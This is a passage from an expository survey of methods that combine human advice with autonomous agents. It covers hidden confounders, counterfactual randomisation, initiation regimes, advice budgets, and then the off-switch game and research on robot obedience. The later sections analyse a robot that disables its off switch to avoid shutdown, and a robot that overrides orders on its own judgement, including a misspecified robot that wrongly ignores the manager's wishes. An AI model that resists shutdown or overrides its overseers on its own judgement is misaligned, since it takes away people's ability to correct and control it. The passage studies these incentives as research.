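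The human's next intention depends on what the agent did, which may not be what the human wanted. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* gives the example of a driver, Doc, and a computer that can override both his turn signal and his steering. If the computer changes the signal before Doc decides how to steer, his steering intention may differ from what it would have been on an undisturbed drive. The computer would then misread his intention if it relied on recordings of undisturbed drives.

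Bareinboim and colleagues restate the theory in their 2026 introduction, but swap the equation's symbols for intended and executed actions. They apply it to the store manager who decides each day whether to restock. Whether or not the store has stock, he earns an average of 0.1 a day by carrying out his intention and 0.9 by doing the opposite. The best policy is therefore always to do the opposite. This earns a discounted total of 9, which implies a discount factor of 0.9.

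The paper's table of Q-values gives 1 for carrying out the manager's intention, which is the total reward from obeying him forever. Q should be the value of obeying him once and then acting as well as possible, which by the paper's equation is 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. The error doesn't change the best policy, since the best action's value of 9 is still larger.

The manager's advice adds much less than the gap between 0.1 and 0.9, because an autonomous agent can usually guess his intention without asking. His intention can be predicted from the stock level nine days out of ten, so an agent that does the opposite of what it predicts earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 a day. The advice raises this by only 0.08. But in the hospital, the physician is equally likely to intend either treatment at each hormone level, so the software cannot predict which.

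Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar equation to learn from recordings of an expert. In one task, the short route to a goal runs through a windy corridor beside lava. The expert can observe the wind, which the learner cannot, and moves forward only when it is favourable. Their equation also depends on the wind being independent from one step to the next. But the finished policy receives no live advice, so the equation averages over what the expert would have intended instead of letting the agent respond to it.

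### When hidden facts persist

Many hidden factors last longer than one patient visit. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models (2026)* deals with the extreme case, in which a hidden factor keeps the same value throughout. Its example is health records that lack a patient's demographic details or underlying conditions.

The pair (s, x′) may then leave out useful information. Suppose half of all patients have a lasting condition that the software cannot observe. The physician recommends the drug at 70% of visits for patients with the condition and at 30% for the others. After one recommendation, the chance that the patient has the condition is 70%, and after three in a row it is 93%. If she recommends the drug twice and then advises against it, the chance is 70%, but software that used only her latest advice would estimate 30%.

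A hidden fact that does not persist can also cause trouble if it affects both the current observed state and the human's intention. Zhang and Bareinboim prove this with an example in which all the variables are yes-or-no. At the second step, the observed state depends on earlier events and on a new hidden fact, A. The human's intention depends on the observed state, on A and on another new hidden fact, B. Knowing B would help the agent because B affects what happens next. The agent cannot separate A from B using only the current state and intention. But if it remembers the first step, it can work out A from the observed state and then B from the intention.

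This is why it isn't always enough to append the advice to the state like any other reading. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) warn against doing so. The example just given is an ordinary MDP for the autonomous agent, which receives no advice, but it stops being one when the advice is added to the state.

The general solution is a POMDP. Its underlying state is the pair (s, u), and at each step the agent observes s and x′. The agent keeps a belief B, which assigns a probability to each possible underlying state, and updates it after every step by Bayes' rule:

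B_new(z, v) ∝ P(x″ | z, v) · Σ_{s, u} P(z, v | s, u, x) · B(s, u),

where z and v are the new observed and hidden states, x″ is the human's new intention, and the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The sum predicts where the last action has led. The first factor then favours the hidden states in which the human would have said what she just said. In the example of the lasting condition, this calculation produces the figures of 93% and 70%.

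Planning over beliefs is much harder because a belief can take infinitely many values, even when there are only a few hidden states. The shortcut is therefore useful where it is valid. In the 2017 simulations, a POMDP planner and an MDP planner found the same policy for the advice-taking agent, as the theory predicts for an MDPUC.

Persistence also gives the autonomous agent a chance to learn what the human knows. If a patient's hidden condition never changes, the software can often infer it from how the patient's readings respond to treatment. The physician's advice may then help at the first few visits but add almost nothing by the fiftieth. She keeps her full advantage only over facts that keep changing or that aren't reflected in any data available to the software.

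### Is the human indispensable?

Zhang and Bareinboim conclude that human advice is "indispensable" if it contains some information about the hidden state. In their 2018 abstract, they argue that human input should generally be considered because hidden facts almost always influence human decision-makers. The theorems support only the weaker conclusion that information about the hidden state is necessary, but not sufficient, for the advice to have value.

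The 2022 theorem covers only humans who react to no hidden facts at all. But the hidden facts a human reacts to may have nothing to do with the outcome, like the gambler's lucky number. The 2026 restatement by Bareinboim and colleagues covers this case. It requires only that no hidden factor affects both the intended action and the result of the agent's choice, and under that condition the two agents again do equally well.

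Even relevant information is worthless if it never changes the best action, as on the casino's lucky nights. Wang, Shi and Qi (2022), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, illustrate this with a single choice between actions 0 and 1. An observed fact S and a hidden fact U are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the reward for action x is 8(x − 0.5)(S − 0.2)(U − 0.3). The adviser names action U with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε.

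The best autonomous policy earns 0.4. With the advice, the agent can earn |0.7 − ε| + |ε − 0.3|. If the adviser always matches U, or never does, the agent can earn 1, so the advice is worth 0.6. But for every ε from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent can earn only 0.4, so the advice is worth nothing. If ε is 0.4, for example, the chance that U is 1 rises from 50% to 60% when the adviser names action 1 and falls to 40% when she names action 0. The best action changes only if that chance falls below 30%, so the agent should do the same thing whatever she says.

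The same reasoning applies to repeated decisions, with Q in place of the immediate reward. If, in every observed state, some action has the highest Q whatever the advice is, the agent loses nothing by ignoring the advice.

This difficulty does not show up in the physician example because, at each hormone level, the immediate results of giving and withholding the drug are equal on average, so even weak evidence is enough to decide the choice. A physician who picked the better treatment only 55% of the time would be useful to the software. If one treatment were much better on average, her advice would have to be much more reliable to change the software's choice.

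### Knowing how the human decides

An agent can know the reward and the dynamics perfectly and still not know whether to follow or reverse the advice. Suppose the hospital replaces its physician with a colleague who picks the better treatment in all eight cases, while the tables for health and hormone levels stay the same. Like her predecessor, she recommends the drug at half of the visits at each hormone level, so counting recommendations would not distinguish the two. But the software should now follow the advice, because continuing to reverse it would leave patients healthy at 18.6% of visits instead of 78.6%.

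The software therefore needs to know the human's habits π_h, how common each combination of hidden facts is, the reward, and the dynamics. Otherwise it has to estimate the result of each action after each intention, as in the casino. Recordings of the human at work are not enough by themselves because, as Huang and colleagues point out, they show what happened when the expert carried out her own choice, but not what would have happened under a different one.

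The physician in the example is also strange, because she notices every relevant fact, responds to it with complete consistency, and is always wrong. The casino had a reason to arrange its machines so that players would lose, but nobody in the hospital has such a motive. The theorems do not require a physician like this. As in the casino, an adviser who was always right would be just as useful to the software, but then the hospital could let her decide.

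The combination can beat both the physician and the software alone only if she has information the software lacks and makes mistakes the software can detect. Suppose she picks the better treatment at 80% of visits and errs at random on the rest. Patients are then healthy at 66.6% of visits, compared with 50% under the autonomous agent, but the software can do no better than follow her every time. If she is instead always right about patients with a low hormone level and always wrong about the others, the software can beat both her and the autonomous agent by following her choices for the first group and reversing them for the second.

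Wang and colleagues give a more believable example of someone with private information and imperfect judgement. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have an implant that stimulates the brain, and the patient can decide when to turn it on and for how long. The device can record the brain's electrical activity, but what the patient feels is difficult to record. Her choices reflect what she feels, though they may not be the best ones for her.

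### Autonomy and optimality

Zhang and Bareinboim describe the results as an inherent trade-off between autonomy and optimality. They compare several types of environment and mark the autonomous agent as falling short of the best result in every type where hidden facts can affect the human's decision. They are right that the agent isn't guaranteed the best result in these types, because each includes environments where it earns less. But it doesn't earn less in every environment of these types. When Wang's adviser has an ε of 0.4, the hidden fact affects her recommendation, yet the agent loses nothing by working alone.

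The theorems assume that advice is free, so they can never show that removing the human is better. A reason to remove her has to come from elsewhere, such as the cost of her time, and must be weighed against what the system would lose without her. The hospital gains about two healthy results for every seven times it asks the physician, which may well be worth her time. The store gains 0.08 a day from asking its manager, so it should stop asking him if each answer costs more than that. It may also be best to ask only on some occasions, a possibility Zhang and Bareinboim study by giving the agent a limited budget of advice.

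## Learning how to use the advice, and how often to ask for it

An agent rarely knows in advance how its adviser decides, so it has to learn from data when to follow her and when to override her. This means estimating E[Y_x | x′], the average outcome of action x among people who intended x′. Hospitals usually have records of ordinary care and sometimes a randomised trial, but neither source contains all of these averages.

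### What trials and records leave out

Records of ordinary care show only how each treatment turned out for the patients whose physicians chose it. An ordinary trial, like the inspectors' test of the casino, overrides people's choices without recording what they intended, so it gives only E[Y_x], the average outcome over everyone.

If there are only two actions, the trial and the records together are enough. Everyone to whom the trial assigned action 1 would have chosen either action 1 or action 2, so

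E[Y_1] = P(x′ = 1) · E[Y_1 | x′ = 1] + P(x′ = 2) · E[Y_1 | x′ = 2].

The trial supplies the left side. The records supply the share of people who intend each action. They also supply E[Y_1 | x′ = 1], which is the average outcome among people who chose action 1 for themselves. That leaves one unknown:

E[Y_1 | x′ = 2] = (E[Y_1] − P(x′ = 1) · E[Y | X = 1]) / P(x′ = 2).

Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) give this formula in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* and note that similar ones are well known in research on how treatments affect the people who receive them. In the casino, players win on each machine 30% of the time in the inspectors' trial and 15% of the time in ordinary play, and half the players are drawn to each machine. The formula gives (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45, the correct win rate for players who go against their inclination. The inspectors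 could therefore have discovered the casino's trick by also watching people play freely, without asking any player what he intended.

The accuracy of the calculation depends on how well the two sources match. If the patients in the trial are healthier than those in the records, that difference biases the estimated effect of overriding the physician. The formula can also magnify small errors, because it divides by the share of people who intend the other action. If that share is 5%, a one-percentage-point error in the trial's result becomes a 20-point error in the answer.

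With three or more actions, there are generally too many unknowns to calculate these averages from any combination of passive observation and ordinary experiments without further assumptions. In the casino with four machines, the win rates under free play and random assignment show at most that players win about 47% of the time on machines they were not drawn to, but they don't show which machine is best for which players. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore treat two actions as the exception.

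### Recording the intention before randomising

The direct solution is to ask people what they intend to do. In counterfactual randomisation, the experimenter interrupts a person about to act, records their choice, and then picks the action to execute at random. The results fill a grid with a row for each intention and a column for each executed action, and the average outcome in each cell estimates E[Y_x | x′]. After 1,000 plays in the two-machine casino, each of the four cells would hold about 250 plays. Win rates would be near 15% in two cells and near 45% in the other two, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

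Once the trial ends, the agent looks up the row for each new person's intention and takes the action with the best average. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe a version that does not wait for a trial to end and runs a separate copy of a standard bandit algorithm for each intention. Each copy adds a bonus to every action's average so far, and the bonus shrinks as the copy tries that action more often. The copy then takes the action with the highest total, so it soon stops trying actions that do badly.

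Theorists measure such algorithms by regret, the reward lost compared with always using the best policy. Here the best policy is the one that makes full use of the person's intention. With K actions and T rounds, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

C · K · √(T log T),

where C is a constant. This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. An agent that ignores intentions keeps losing at the same rate forever, which is 0.15 wins per round in the casino.

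Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that this steady loss is at least 0.5 per round in some environments. They give the casino as an example, but its payouts are not extreme enough to produce a loss that large. That would require a casino in which players always lose on the machine they are drawn to and always win on the other.

Recording intentions does slow learning, because each copy of the algorithm learns only from the rounds with its own intention. The regret bound grows with K, whereas the bound for a single copy that ignores intentions grows with √K, although that bound measures regret against a weaker policy. With four actions, the bound is therefore twice as large for the agent that uses intentions. If the advice turns out to be worthless, the agent has learned more slowly without any benefit.

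The method extends to repeated decisions if the agent adds the intention to the state, as in the MDPUC. Regret again grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that agents that ignore intentions lose at least 0.08 per step in some environments, the same amount as the daily value of the store manager's advice.

Zhang and Bareinboim simulated this kind of learning with the physician who always picks the worse treatment. Neither agent knew the dynamics at the start. The advice-taking agent earned an average reward of about 79.3, the autonomous agent 50.2, random treatment 49.2 and the physician 19.2. These averages are close to the percentages of healthy visits calculated earlier, where the autonomous agent also did slightly better than chance. The match fits the guess that an episode is 100 visits.

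Old records can speed up the learning because they already provide data on cases in which the intended and executed actions match. When Zhang and Bareinboim gave the advice-taking agent 5,000 observations of the physician at work, it settled on a good policy after 2 episodes instead of 25, with the same final performance.

### When nobody may overrule the person

Counterfactual randomisation requires someone to overrule people at random, at least for a while. In *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) object that overruling a doctor's or patient's decision is often impossible or unethical, so the necessary data may never exist. They point out that about half of patients with chronic illnesses do not take their prescribed medicines.

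Their alternative reverses the order of events. The algorithm recommends a treatment, the person decides what to do, and the algorithm observes both the decision and the outcome. A doctor who departs from a recommendation may have information that the algorithm lacks, so the algorithm can learn from her departures.

This information is easy to misuse. Della Penna and colleagues describe rich patients, who are healthier and always take a treatment, and poor patients, who take it only if a doctor prescribes it. The treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Suppose that the groups are equally large, that wellbeing without treatment is 1 for the rich and 0 for the poor, and that the algorithm recommends treatment half the time. Average wellbeing is then about 0.42 among people who take the treatment and 0 among those who don't. An algorithm that attributes each outcome to the treatment actually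 taken would therefore rate the harmful treatment as beneficial. If it instead attributes outcomes to its own recommendations, the average is 0.25 after recommending treatment and 0.375 after advising against it, so it correctly rates advising against treatment as better.

But crediting outcomes to the recommendation discards any information in people's departures from it, and in other populations this makes learning slower. Della Penna and colleagues therefore run several crediting rules side by side and use another algorithm to learn which works best. In simulations based on data from a large stroke trial, their best method saved 9.2 more lives than random assignment, while the best method that ignored compliance saved 7.9 more.

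This approach respects the person's authority, but it gives up most of the benefit of knowing the person's intended action. The algorithm learns what the person wanted only after it has made its recommendation, so it cannot use that information for that patient. It can learn to give better recommendations on average, but the casino's software could not use each player's intention to send them to the other machine.

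Whether someone can be overruled also varies within a single system. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) includes this variation in its theory. Its agent starts with a list of the interventions that the experimenter can carry out, and considers only the counterfactual actions that the list supports. It then discards redundant actions while always keeping a best one.

### Superoptimal regimes

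Biostatisticians have developed the same idea under different names. They call a rule for assigning treatments a regime. Their term for the intended action x′ is the natural treatment value, meaning the treatment a patient would get if no regime assigned it. A conventional optimal regime uses only the patient's recorded characteristics, L, and even a perfect trial can find only the best regime of this kind.

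In 2024, Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet proposed regimes for single decisions that also use the natural treatment value x′, the treatment the physician intends. For each patient, such a regime picks the treatment x with the highest E[Y_x | L, x′]. They called these regimes superoptimal because the regimes do at least as well as the conventional optimum. The regimes also do at least as well as current practice, since one available rule is to carry out whatever the physician intends. If the estimates are right, combining an adviser and an algorithm in this way therefore does at least as well as using either alone.

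A hospital could also use this comparison to test whether its database is missing anything important before it automates a decision. If the superoptimal regime beats the conventional one, the physicians must be responding to something relevant that the records lack.

For repeated decisions, the superoptimal regime uses the patient's history and the physician's intention at every visit. This makes it at least as good as the alternatives, but the physician must be asked each time what she would do, even if the software has been overriding her for years.

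### Why people may stop giving real advice

Laurendeau and colleagues doubt that the answers would remain useful. People who cannot act on their choice have little reason to state it, or even to think about it. Those who have repeatedly seen the algorithm do something else may answer even less reliably. This argument about incentives is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect over repeated decisions, because nobody has yet run a trial that records intentions throughout them.

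In the physician example, 85% of patients with a low hormone level are healthy after a visit if the software reverses the physician's honest choice. If she becomes so tired of being overruled that she answers by tossing a coin half the time, the figure falls to 70%. If she always tosses a coin, it falls to 55%, which is what the software achieves without her.

As with a change of physician, counting recommendations would not reveal the problem. Only the patients' outcomes would, and those take time to collect.

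She may also answer strategically, for example by saying the opposite of what she wants. If she does this and the software keeps using its old estimates, only 25% of her patients with a low hormone level will be healthy.

### Following the human until it is time to switch

Laurendeau and colleagues propose initiation regimes as a way around the incentive problem. At each visit, an initiation regime accepts or overrides the physician's choice, based on that choice and the patient's history. After the first override, the algorithm makes every decision without consulting the physician. It still uses the patient's records and the physician's choices up to and including the visit at which it took over.

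The physician's choices therefore take effect at every visit until the switch, after which her opinion is no longer needed. This gives her a reason to choose carefully before then. The switch can come at different times for different patients, depending on how their treatment has gone.

Current practice is the initiation regime in which the algorithm never takes over, and the conventional optimal regime is the one in which it takes over at the first visit and disregards the physician's choice. The best initiation regime must therefore do at least as well as both. The abstract's claim that it will "outperform" them is slightly stronger than the theorem, which allows for ties and proves that the advantage is strict in some environments. The guarantee applies to the truly best initiation regime, and one estimated from limited data may do worse.

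Superoptimal regimes do at least as well as initiation regimes, since they can use the physician's intention at every visit. In the physician example, the gap would be very large. Her choices are so bad that the best initiation regime does the opposite of what she intends at the first visit. After that, it makes decisions without her input, and patients are healthy at about 50% of visits. If the software kept asking for her intention, patients would be healthy at 78.6% of visits.

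Initiation regimes work better when the human is a good decision-maker whose advantage fades. Laurendeau and colleagues have in mind a physician who can see early on that a patient is frail or is not taking the medicine. Later, test results and responses to treatment enter the records, so the algorithm has most of the information she has. Her advantage fades in the same way if it depends on a hidden condition that never changes.

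Some medical protocols already have this form. In childhood leukaemia, physicians adjust doses and supportive care during the first phase of chemotherapy, using information that mostly goes unrecorded. At the end of this phase, a test measures the number of remaining leukaemia cells, the strongest recorded predictor of relapse. The protocol then assigns further treatment by risk group. In a 1998 anticoagulant trial, physicians likewise chose the early doses for most patients in the group assigned to computer dosing. In these cases people fixed the time of the switch beforehand, whereas an initiation regime would learn it from data.

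The best regime can be computed backwards from the last visit, without comparing every possible regime. Laurendeau and colleagues still count the possible regimes to show how much simpler the problem is. With ten decisions between two treatments and no other information, there are 1,024 conventional regimes, 3,070 initiation regimes and more than a million superoptimal ones.

### Which trials can find the switching time

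An ordinary trial combined with records is not enough to find the best initiation regime, even though it was enough for a single decision between two treatments. To evaluate a switch at the second visit, researchers need patients whose physicians chose freely at the first visit and who then received a random treatment at the second. The trial has no such patients because it assigned treatments from the start, and the records have none because nobody was ever assigned a treatment. Laurendeau and colleagues compare this combination with three other designs:

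| Design | What happens at each decision | Groups needed for two decisions | Finds the best initiation regime | Finds the superoptimal regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial plus records | Trial patients get a random treatment, and others follow their physician throughout | 5 | No | No |
| Staggered entry | A lottery decides whether each patient enters the trial now or follows the physician for longer | 7 | Yes | No |
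| Recorded intentions | The physician states a choice, then a lottery picks the treatment | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Three-way lottery | The physician states a choice, then a lottery picks one treatment, the other, or the physician's choice | 9 | Yes | Yes |

Staggered entry doesn't require physicians to make choices that won't take effect. Some patients enter the trial at the second visit, while others follow their physician at that visit and enter later. Comparing the two groups gives the quantities needed for the two-action formula. We can then use the formula to calculate what would have happened to patients whose physician the algorithm overrode.

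Researchers already run similar studies, in which they follow a large group of people and randomly offer treatment to some of them. For example, one study recruited 856 women aged 45 to 64 and offered treatment to a random selection of those with frequent or severe hot flushes. This study would count as staggered entry if the researchers had also recorded the women's earlier treatments and characteristics.

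Designs that record intentions need fewer groups or reveal more, but they bring back the incentive problem. The three-way lottery may reduce that problem, because the physician knows her answer will sometimes decide the treatment.

### The back-pain example

Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate the method with a 630-patient trial of treatments for chronic lower back pain. Each patient was first randomly assigned either duloxetine, an antidepressant also used for pain, or a programme of self-care. Three months later, a second random assignment was made between exercise with manual therapy and a form of psychotherapy. The outcome is a score for pain and its effects on daily life, which Laurendeau and colleagues reverse so that 10 is best.

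The real trial did not record what the physicians would have recommended, so it cannot be used to find an initiation regime. Laurendeau and colleagues instead used simulated data, with 630 patients in a trial and 1,000 in ordinary care. They estimated the regimes from these data and tested them on 20,000 more simulated patients. With staggered entry, the average scores were:

| Regime | Original simulation | Modified simulation |
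|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 9.80 | 8.64 |
| Conventional optimal regime | 9.88 | 10.55 |
| Best initiation regime | 10.10 | 11.23 |

The two designs that record intentions gave similar results. In the original simulation, their initiation regimes scored about 0.3 points above the conventional optimum, compared with about 0.2 for staggered entry. In the modified simulation, where the hidden factor alters the treatments' effects differently, the advantage grew to about 0.7.

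Several of these averages are above 10, the top of the real scale, so the simulation does not reproduce actual pain scores and the differences have no clear clinical meaning. The simulation's designers also added the hidden factor themselves. The example shows that the method can find and use private information when it exists, but it is not evidence that physicians who treat back pain have any.

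### A budget for advice

Even honest and useful advice takes somebody's time. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore study a hybrid agent, which decides at each step whether to ask for it. If the agent asks, it sees the action the human intends and may follow or override it. If it doesn't ask, it acts on the observed state alone. A budget δ limits how much of the time it may ask. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a car that may call on its driver for at most 10% of the journey.

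The value of a small budget depends on how well the agent does without advice. If the store's software asks its manager on a random tenth of days, it earns 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.828 a day, barely more than the 0.82 it earns without him.

Zhang and Bareinboim find the best hybrid policy with a linear program, which is a standard way to solve an MDP and which computers can solve efficiently. The unknowns are the discounted number of times that the agent takes each action in each situation. The total reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the constraints that make them consistent with the dynamics are also linear. The budget adds one more linear constraint.

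Two further constraints make the problem hard to solve. The agent's decision whether to ask must not depend on the human's intention, because the agent cannot know the intention before it asks. If it does not ask, its action must not depend on the intention either. Zhang and Bareinboim write both constraints as equalities between fractions with unknowns in the numerators and denominators. Multiplying these out leaves products of unknowns, so the program is neither linear nor convex. In a non-convex problem, a method that improves a plan step by step can get stuck on one that is not the best. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore use more elaborate methods for polynomial problems.

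The difficulty can be avoided in an MDPUC because the hidden facts are new at each step. The probability of each intention in a given state is therefore a fixed number that does not depend on what the agent does. For example, the physician intends to give the drug at half of the visits at each hormone level, so she must also have intended it at exactly half of the visits at which the software gives the drug without asking her. This requirement is linear, and the same substitution works for the decision whether to ask, so the whole problem is an ordinary linear program.

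The table compares the published results for the physician example with the best possible long-run results, calculated from the corrected tables. The comparison again assumes that the published totals cover 25,000 visits.

| Budget for asking | Published total | Healthy visits implied | Best possible healthy visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,162 | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 13,023 | 52.1% | 52.9% |
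| 50% | 15,580 | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| 90% | 18,736 | 74.9% | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | 19,650 | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The published policies come fairly close to the best possible ones. The agent with a 10% advice budget asked at 12% of visits, and the one with a 90% budget asked at 88%. These mismatches may arise because the budget counts early visits more heavily than later ones.

In this example, each additional question is worth almost the same. Asking raises the chance of a healthy result by 30 percentage points whether the hormone level is low or high, so the software gains little by choosing when to ask. It has only a slight reason to ask first about patients with a low level, because it gives up some control over the next hormone level when it acts on the physician's advice, and it gives up more when the current level is high.

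The timing would matter much more if her advice were useful only for some patients. Suppose mood and wealth made no difference to patients with a high level. The agent should then ask only about patients with a low level, who account for about 47% of visits under that policy. An agent allowed to ask at 47% of visits would do as well as one with no limit, but it would waste more than half of its questions if it spread them evenly across all visits.

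If each question has a known cost, the agent does not need a budget. It can ask whenever advice about the current state is worth more than the question costs, counting the effects on later visits to that state. A budget makes more sense when the human has a fixed number of hours available, or when nobody can say what an hour is worth.

### When several agents share one person

A fixed budget also doesn't account for the other demands on the person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several AI agents that work for the same person. In its running example, a purchasing manager has several agents, each handling one purchase and missing one specification. An agent can search old orders for the specification, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

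The specification is in the old orders with probability p. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p · α · (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p · (1 − α)^k).

If p and α are both 0.5, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. Each failure makes it more likely that the specification is not there, so at some point the agent should stop searching. Searches, questions and answers all have costs, and so does each period that a purchase remains unfinished. The manager is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

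Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because the manager can answer while the agent keeps working, whereas a search would take up the agent's own time. An agent that asked only when it had run out of other things to do would often have to wait for the answer. The agent may also do better to keep searching after it asks, and to withdraw the question if the search succeeds first.

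With several agents, no rule that treats each task separately is always best, because every question can delay the others. The exact optimum soon becomes impractical to compute as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. The loss for a pair, minus the losses for its two tasks alone, measures how much the tasks delay each other by sharing the manager. The controller uses these figures to estimate the loss for each possible plan.

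In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's costs averaged 0.07% above the optimum and were 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask. In a test with language-model agents, which completed all their purchasing tasks correctly, the method had the lowest average cost in every setting.

Two other methods from 2026, both described by Wang and colleagues, consider one question at a time. Dong and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort of answering it. Suri and colleagues use the value of perfect information to decide whether to ask about a missing setting for a software tool. Both methods resemble the rule of asking whenever the benefit of the advice outweighs the burden of asking, so they don't account for the delay that one agent's question causes for another.

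The purchasing model and the hybrid agent rest on nearly opposite assumptions about the human. In the purchasing model, the manager is hard to reach but always answers correctly, so the agents never have to learn to interpret his answers. Zhang and Bareinboim's physician answers whenever the software asks, up to its budget, but her advice is useful only to software that has learned to reverse it. Neither method covers the case where several programs share a physician and each must learn to interpret her advice.

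## Arguments from doubtful goals, wrong models and responsibility

The methods so far assume that the agent has the right goal and needs a person only for what she knows about the current case. But a person may be worth keeping even if the agent can see everything about the case, because its designers may have given it the wrong reward or its model of the world may be mistaken. Somebody may also have to be held responsible for what it does.

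### The off-switch game

Suppose a cleaning robot finds empty cans on the desks in an office. It can see that the cans are empty, but it doesn't know whether the staff want a robot touching their desks. Let U be the value to the staff of the robot clearing the desks. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to U = +10 and 0.4 to U = −10.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch or otherwise bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to maximise U, which only the human knows.

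If the robot acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and the human judges perfectly, she allows the plan when U is +10 and stops it when U is −10, so the robot can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain from deferring to a perfect judge is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

which is 6 − 2 = 4 here. This is the value-of-advice inequality again, with the person's own preferences as the hidden fact, so the gain is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either above or below zero.

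A robot that reasons this way has no motive to disable its off switch, but one that assumes its reward function is correct often does, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because it can't get more reward once it is off.

The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If she pressed the switch half the time at random, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

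The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If its belief about U is a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, a perfect judge adds about 3.1. With a standard deviation of 1, she adds less than 0.01. If the robot knows U exactly, both terms of the formula are equal, so the gain is zero. If it knows that U is +10, for example, it gets 10 by acting, 10 by waiting for a perfect judge, and 9 by waiting for a judge who errs one time in ten.

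Doubt about the goal is therefore a reason to keep a human in the loop only as long as the doubt lasts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot that knows a person's preferences perfectly may still not know something important about the world that she knows. That would also be a reason to keep her in the loop, but it is the hidden-state argument from earlier sections.

### Fallible judges

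Real judges make mistakes. If the human is wrong with probability e, whichever value U has, deferring to her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Deferring yields the same 2 as acting at once when the judge's error rate, e, is 0.4. The robot's choice to clear the desks is also wrong 40% of the time, so the robot should defer only if the judge is wrong less often than the robot is. This rule holds because a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses.

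The value of deferring also depends on which kind of mistake the judge makes. If she never blocks a good plan but lets a bad one through with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 4e. This never falls below 2, the value of acting without asking, so even a judge who approves everything does no harm apart from the time she takes. If she blocks every bad plan but also blocks good ones with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 6e, and the robot should stop asking once e passes two thirds.

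Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err more often when less is at stake. In their model, the human allows a plan worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β makes her choices more random. With β = 10, she misjudges a plan worth 1 or −1 about 48% of the time, but a plan worth 30 or −30 only 5% of the time. They give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

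*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers players who see only part of the situation. Even a perfectly rational person may then stop a good plan because she lacks information the robot has, and the loss is as great as from any other mistake.

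Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but achieved less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. Only the human knows the reward, but the robot can learn about it from her orders and may disobey them.

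Suppose the office manager tells the robot every day whether to clear the desks. She always wants them cleared, but she gives the wrong order one day in five. An obedient robot does what she wants 80% of the time. After eleven orders, a robot that goes by the majority of her orders so far does what she wants about 99% of the time and disobeys about one order in five.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse than one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. The worse the human's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying some of them, although it also takes longer to learn what she wants. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are right. The robot can gradually learn a preference that never changes, just as it can learn about a lasting medical condition, and then it no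 longer needs the person to state it.

These results assume that the robot's model allows for the person's true preferences. Suppose the manager makes no mistakes and wants the desks left alone on Fridays, when people leave their work spread out over the weekend. If the robot's model doesn't include the day of the week, it treats each Friday order as a mistake and clears the desks anyway. It then does what she wants only 80% of the time, while the obedient robot does so every time.

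Milli and colleagues find that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out features the person cares about. If the model includes extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeys more but still does better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore suggest giving the robot a more complex model, so that it errs on the side of obedience.

They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. One kind of robot infers the preferences that best explain the orders it has received. Such a robot should follow almost any first order, because some set of preferences will usually explain it. If it would repeatedly refuse first orders, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should become more obedient.

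### Certain and mistaken

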